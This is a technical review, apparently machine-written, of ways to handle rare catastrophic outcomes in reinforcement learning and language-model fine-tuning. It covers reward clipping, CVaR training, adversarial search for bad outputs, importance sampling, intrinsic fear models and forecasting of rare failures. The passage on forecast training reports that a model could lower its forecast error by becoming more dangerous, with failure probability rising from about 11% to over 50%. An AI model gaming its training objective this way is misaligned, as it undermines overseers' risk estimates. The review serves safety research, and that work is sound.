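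Li and colleagues, by contrast, limit extreme scores further because they treat them as errors. They measure each answer's score from a robust centre and smoothly limit its distance from that centre. To test this, they took 5,000 saved groups of 16 scores and shifted one score in each. After a strong shift, ordinary normalisation left 3.5% of the contrast among the other answers, while theirs left 52%. The full method, which also changes how the program combines token probabilities, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.3 to 4 percentage points.

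Those gains come from tasks where an extreme score is probably a scoring error. For the test gamble, suppose both of the method's limits are 1, the values used when the method was tested, and the centre is the simplest version. The disaster then counts as −1 before the final division, and the advantages of the risky answers sum to about +3.6 even in a group that contains the disaster.

Some programs bound the rewards before GRPO begins. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) trains a medical model on several rewards, standardises each one with statistics fixed at the start of training, and clips the result to ±δ. The fixed statistics avoid the shifting divisor, but clipping limits how low the reward for a dangerous answer can go.

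Dropping the division may not be enough if disasters are very rare, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, also divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty and with a negligible stabilising constant, multiplying all rewards by the same number leaves training unchanged. That is harmless, but the same mechanism limits the effect of a single enormous gradient. At PyTorch's default settings, one such gradient moves a weight by at most about 32 times the learning rate in total, however large the disaster. If thousands of ordinary batches pass between disasters, the combined effect of those batches can be larger.

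### Training on the worst answers

Another approach is to change the training objective to CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, did this with PPO and two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In one task, the model completed film reviews and received higher rewards for positive sentiment. In two others, it continued online text and received higher rewards for avoiding toxic language.

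In each round, the model completed a batch of prompts and trained only on the completions with the lowest returns. The share used for training shrank gradually, following Greenberg and colleagues' schedule, from the whole batch to the worst 40% for reviews and the worst 20% for comments in the Jigsaw dataset. The next table compares this method with ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text, so lower is better.

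| Task and model | Tail score, ordinary | Tail score, risk-averse | Average score, ordinary → risk-averse | Perplexity, ordinary → risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | 44.3 → 47.4 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 → 1.24 | 22.1 → 23.0 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 → 4.58 | 147 → 155 |

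The average score rose along with the tail score, so the only visible drawback was a 4–7% increase in perplexity. But "tail" here means the most negative or toxic prompts, such as a review that begins by calling the film awful. The model handled these difficult openings better, but the results don't measure how often it gave a terrible answer to an ordinary prompt. The rewards came from classifiers whose scores stayed within a few points of zero, so no completion could be thousands of times worse than another. The PPO program also whitened the advantages.

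Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst fraction α of the answers the model might give. This definition is closer to the problem of rare disasters. They also give the model α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. A small additional network learns the threshold below which an answer counts as part of the tail.

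They ran their main experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at values in between. The table gives Pythia-70M's results on film reviews, scored by the probability of positive sentiment, and on a safety task, where a cost model rates harmfulness. Higher scores are better on both tasks. The first two rows are models trained at one level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

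| Training | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 only | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| α = 0.9 only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| One model for all levels | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On reviews, training on the worst 10% more than doubled the tail score but lowered the broader average by 0.10. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the review scores varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. On the safety task, the cautious model did better on both measures. The adjustable model matched the best fixed model at each level, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time.

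Two of the three tasks used probabilities as rewards. Because these lie between 0 and 1, a disastrous answer that occurs once in a thousand samples can lower CVaR at α = 0.1 by at most 0.01. The theory behind the method also assumes bounded returns. An α of 0.1 is only mildly cautious for disasters this rare, but a much lower α would require many more answers per prompt.

### Looking for bad answers on purpose

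Both CVaR methods wait for the model to produce a bad answer by chance, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find such answers. It learns to imitate the distribution

probability under the main model × e^(−βr)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. The main model then trains on its own answers as usual, while an extra term directly lowers the probability of the bad answers that the second model finds.

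The search can make rare answers common in training. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a reward of −7 and the rest have a reward of 2. At β = 1, the bad answers make up about 89% of the target distribution. The size of a loss affects how often the search should find an answer. Once an answer is found, however, the extra term pushes equally hard against a bad answer and a disastrous one.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method, called RePULSe, on DistilGPT2 with one prompt and answers of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the probability of a swear word exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

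They then trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. An answer counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM, whose rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for Llama, whose rewards usually ranged from −10 to 10. The rewards were not clipped, but the reward models had narrow ranges, and the test counted bad answers without measuring how bad they were.

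RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of sampled answers and RePULSe half as many updates. It achieved better combinations of average return and bad-answer rate with both models, though with the smaller model this held only where bad answers were already rare. It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts.

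RePULSe's advantage depended on training the main model nearly to convergence. With a weaker KL penalty, training takes longer to converge, and ordinary methods with four passes through the data stayed well ahead of RePULSe with two. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search for bad answers to be harder when the original model seldom gives them, because the second model then has few examples to learn from. If the search succeeds with a more capable model, developers have to keep the second model secure because it generates harmful text.

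## How often disasters are sampled and what tests of trained agents show

An agent that takes the risky action in the test gamble may have seen many disasters and given them too little weight, or it may never have seen one. It behaves the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. Removing a reward clip helps only if the agent's data includes disasters. While the clip counts each disaster as −1, collecting more of them doesn't help.

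### The arithmetic of missing disasters

If each risky try has probability p of disaster, the chance of getting through n independent tries without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 tries at p = 0.001, this gives the 37% mentioned earlier.

Tests of the finished agent have the same weakness. If the agent always gambles, a test of 100 episodes will show no disaster about 90% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest disaster rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, after n clean tests:

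p ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a disaster, the true disaster rate could therefore still be almost 3%. If each disaster loses 10,000 points, the agent would then lose an average of about 300 points per episode to disasters. Gambling is the better choice only if disasters occur in fewer than one in 20,000 episodes, and showing that would take about 60,000 episodes without a disaster.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car's maker would have to test it for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying.

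### Making disasters common in a simulator

A simulator can use importance sampling to produce disasters more often than they occur in the real world. To keep the averages right, the program then multiplies each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated probability.

Suppose a simulator raises the probability of disaster in the test gamble from 0.001 to 0.5. Each disaster gets a weight of 0.002 and counts as −20, and each ordinary payoff gets a weight of 1.998. The average is still

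0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 1.998 = −9.001

but the standard deviation falls from 316 to 11. After 1,000 tries, the standard error is about 0.35 instead of 10.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built this into TD learning. They assumed that the true probability of the rare event is known, that the event doesn't depend on the agent's action, and that the simulator can change its frequency. With w for the weight, their TD error is

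w (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)

Their algorithm also learns how often to simulate the event. It sets the simulated probability to |T| / (|T| + |U|), where T is the event's contribution to the value and U is the contribution of ordinary outcomes. In the test gamble these contributions are −10 and 0.999, so the simulator should produce a disaster 91% of the time. The standard deviation then falls to 6.3, and the agent needs about 2,500 times fewer samples for the same precision.

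Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on small random tasks with a rare jackpot, which had a probability of 0.001 and an average reward of 10,000. Ordinary TD learning produced less accurate estimates even when it was given 2,300 steps for every step of their method. They also evaluated a fixed policy for a telecommunications network between ten cities. The network had no spare links, so any failure left traffic undelivered. Each link failed about once in four years, and the algorithm raised this rate to about once in 54 days. The algorithm's estimates settled quickly, while those of ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and needed much longer runs to reach the same value. *FIRE* (2022) later used the same weights in Q-learning, for edge-computing networks in which failures are rare.

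*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended this idea to an agent whose policy is still changing, and removed the need to know in advance which events matter. The method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the simulator's settings, such as the wind in a helicopter task, to make the policy gradient less noisy. In one test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy-gradient agent improved only in normal episodes, which made up nearly all its data but hardly affected its average return. OFFER learned to simulate the rare event in 80–90% of episodes, depending on the version of the task, and did far better overall.

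Importance sampling doesn't undo clipping. If the program clips rewards to [−1, 1] before applying the weights, the risky action's average reward is 0.998 at every simulated disaster rate. If it clips each ordinary TD error at κ = 1 and then multiplies it by its weight, the estimate is 0.999, the same Huber mean as before. If it instead clips Frank and colleagues' weighted error, the estimate depends on how often disasters are simulated. It is −10.9 when they make up 91% of the simulated outcomes and about 1 when they make up 10%.

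TD learning can also make better use of rare events without a special simulator. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that in tasks with a finite number of states, a least-squares version of TD needs far less data than averaging over whole episodes. TD learning can combine the beginning of one episode with the end of another, so no single episode has to contain the whole path to a disaster, although the final step of that path still has to appear somewhere in the data.

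### Replay that favours large errors

DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Prioritised replay draws steps with large TD errors more often, so an agent can learn many times from one disaster. How much this helps depends on the loss function.

Suppose the program draws each step with a probability proportional to |e|ᵃ, where e is its current TD error. The average pull of a step on the estimate is then proportional to

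|e|ᵃ × e with squared error

|e|ᵃ × clip(e, −κ, κ) with the Huber loss

*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) shows that with squared error, prioritised replay in effect minimises a power of the error higher than two. It therefore exaggerates rare disasters. With the Huber loss, prioritised replay restores some of the weight that clipping removed. The table shows where the estimate for the risky action settles.

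| Loss | Replay exponent a | Estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 (uniform) | −9.001 | Safe |
| Squared error | 0.6 | −131 | Safe |
| Huber, κ = 1 | 0 (uniform) | 0.999 | Risky |
| Huber, κ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.58 | Risky |
| Huber, κ = 1 | 1 | −9.001 | Safe |

In the last row, replay exactly cancels the clipping. Every error is larger than κ, so each update has the same size, but the program samples each step in proportion to its error. Each step's total effect is therefore proportional to its error, as in ordinary TD learning.

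Programs with prioritised replay usually also apply importance weights to reduce the bias from uneven sampling. If these weights fully correct the sampling, the Huber estimate goes back to 0.999. Clipping rewards also limits how much prioritised replay can favour disasters, because a disaster that counts as −1 produces an error of only about 2.

### Disasters that an agent forgets

An agent can also learn to avoid a disaster and later forget it. Suppose a replay buffer holds 100,000 steps, and an agent that has learned to play safe takes the risky action in only 1% of them, to explore. If 1 in 1,000 risky actions causes a disaster, the buffer contains one disaster on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. When it contains none, training favours the risky action again.

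*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) tests a DQN agent on a simple game. A player on a slope earns more for standing higher up, but falls off and ends the episode by going too far. The agent quickly learned to stay on the slope, but with further training it drifted towards a policy of always climbing and fell again. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the falls have left the replay buffer.

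Their solution is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the program never deletes the dangerous ones. The agent's target becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the climbing game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. Simply replaying catastrophic states more often did not improve on DQN.

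A fear model has to predict a disaster early enough for the agent to avoid it. When agents balanced a pole on a cart, a fear model that looked five steps ahead sometimes failed because it was already too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps. On three Atari games, where they treated every lost life as a catastrophe, agents with a fear model scored higher than agents without one, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) revisits the idea of fear as an internal reward.

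A fear model learns from labels that mark catastrophes, so clipping rewards doesn't affect it. It also replaces a rare, enormous loss with a small penalty on every visit to a dangerous state. The agent still learns from that penalty under the Huber loss because the error recurs on every visit.

However, F is not the true probability of disaster, because half the training examples are dangerous by design. Suppose the agent passes through an intermediate state whenever it gambles, and that state makes up all the dangerous examples and half the safe ones. The fear model would then estimate the probability of disaster there at 67% instead of 0.1%. With λ = 1 the agent would play safe, but it would also refuse a harmless gamble whose rare loss was only one point. Lipton and colleagues prove that the method reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states,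 but in that gamble the best policy enters one every time.

### Searching for failures

A tester can often find failures faster by choosing the starting conditions instead of drawing them at random. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who drew starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

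So few failures are not enough to train a network to predict them. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. Their network learned which starting conditions were dangerous. The tester then drew a random sample of starting conditions and tried the ones the network rated most dangerous. The table gives the median over five agents.

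| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | With the failure predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen, so Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate by sampling dangerous conditions more often and correcting the result with importance weights. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes to estimate the true rate within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

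They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the tester could not rank them. With the failure predictor, the tester chose an agent more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. One humanoid agent had learned to handle the starting poses that caused falls during training, so replaying only those poses found no failures. The method also needs some starting conditions to make failure more likely than others. It can't help with the test gamble, where every try starts the same way and the disaster is pure chance.

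In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) go further by adjusting the sampling at every step of an episode, so a tester can make chance events during the episode more common, as Frank and colleagues did. Corso and colleagues report more accurate estimates than several other methods on a control task.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

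Language models receive far more inputs after release than any test can cover. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a harmful reply that only one prompt in a hundred million is likely to cause. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred that cause it.

Importance sampling is one way to estimate the risk of a rare disaster. In 2025, Wu and Hilton compared how well it and extrapolation from a distribution fitted to a model's raw output scores estimate how often a rare output occurs. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

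They build on a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. For each test prompt, the tester calculates the probability p of a bad output, even if the model doesn't produce one, and converts it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. The tester fits the line to the top scores, usually the top ten, and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand scores −2 or higher, where −2 means a 0.06% chance of a bad output, and the score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast score for the worst prompt in a million is then −0.5, which means a 19% chance of a bad output.

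The forecast fails if the most dangerous prompts are of a kind missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on real prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models.

They then trained models to make the forecast accurate. In each round, the program randomly splits the training prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands for real use, forecasts the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. A model could also reduce this error by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without safeguards, the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score.

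One experiment used a small language model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. One training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A second method, which trained the model directly to lower its risk, reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made leaks far less likely.

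Forecast training had a smaller advantage in a gridworld where about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for simply maximising the return. After a further statistical correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for maximising the return. Forecast training also lowered the worst expected loss slightly more.

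These scores measure risk for each prompt or layout, so the method can forecast which inputs will be worst. It can't reveal a disaster whose probability the tester can't calculate. It also doesn't help in the test gamble before the first disaster occurs, and neither do the fitted tails described earlier.

### When two measures of the tail disagree

Even with enough test episodes, the result depends on what the tester counts. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network. One version maximised reward alone, while another also had limits on disruptive actions, such as a budget of 50 restorations per episode, because restoring a computer takes it offline. Silva called an episode catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded a fixed threshold.

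| Policy | Average return | Average of worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes | Restorations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 355 |
| With limits | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 15.5 |
| Do nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0 |

The agents with limits had no catastrophic episodes but a much worse CVaR than the reward-only agents, so which agents rank higher depends on the measure. CVaR is calculated from the return, which adds up all the harm to the network, while the catastrophe rate counts only episodes above an alert threshold. Neither measure includes the restoration budget, which the reward-only agents exceeded in every episode.

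Doing nothing (the last row) also produced no catastrophic episodes, and its average and worst returns were both slightly better than those of the agents with limits. Having no catastrophic episodes under this threshold therefore doesn't show that an agent defended the network well, or that catastrophes are impossible. The agents with limits ran for 600 episodes, so even if the episodes were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%.

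CVaR can also miss rare disasters. At the 10% level, a disaster with probability 0.001 per episode makes up a hundredth of the tail. A test of 600 episodes would have a 55% chance of including no such disaster, and CVaR would then look normal. To show both how often disasters happen and how bad they are, a tester has to report the two separately, along with the number of episodes.

### Testing the effect of clipping directly

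Experiments that vary clipping or the Huber loss compare scores. Examples are van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments on Atari and Andrychowicz and colleagues' on simulated robots. Lipton and colleagues counted catastrophes, but varied the fear model and not the clipping. Silva's agents used clipped value losses and clipped gradients throughout.

Score comparisons can show whether clipping helps an agent learn ordinary behaviour, and they can reveal a disaster common enough to appear in most evaluations. For rarer disasters, they can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose a clipped agent always takes the gamble and an unclipped one always plays safe. In about 90% of 100-episode evaluations, the clipped agent averages 1 per episode and the unclipped agent 0.5. Across five such evaluations, there is a 61% chance that no disaster occurs. If one does, the average for that evaluation drops to about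 −99, but the median of the five averages hardly changes.

A direct test would vary both clipping and the frequency of disasters. The next table gives the share of agents that should end up gambling, calculated by assuming that each learns the average payoff from 1,000 risky tries.

| Rewards | Disasters at their natural rate | Disasters in half of tries, with importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 37% | About 0% |
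| Clipped to [−1, 1] | 100% | 100% |

If making disasters more common changes the agent's choice, the problem was missing samples. If the agent gambles in both columns, the clip is the cause. The test needs the importance weights because, without them, a clipped agent would choose the safe option once simulated disasters made up more than a quarter of its tries, and the clip would appear harmless.

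In a gridworld or a simple betting task, the tester should record how often the agent takes the risky action. Even if the agent gambled every time, the tester would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. In driving or robotics, a single action seldom reveals the risk, so the tester would need a search like Uesato and colleagues'. The search should use a separate failure predictor for each agent, because agents trained with and without clipping may fail in different situations.
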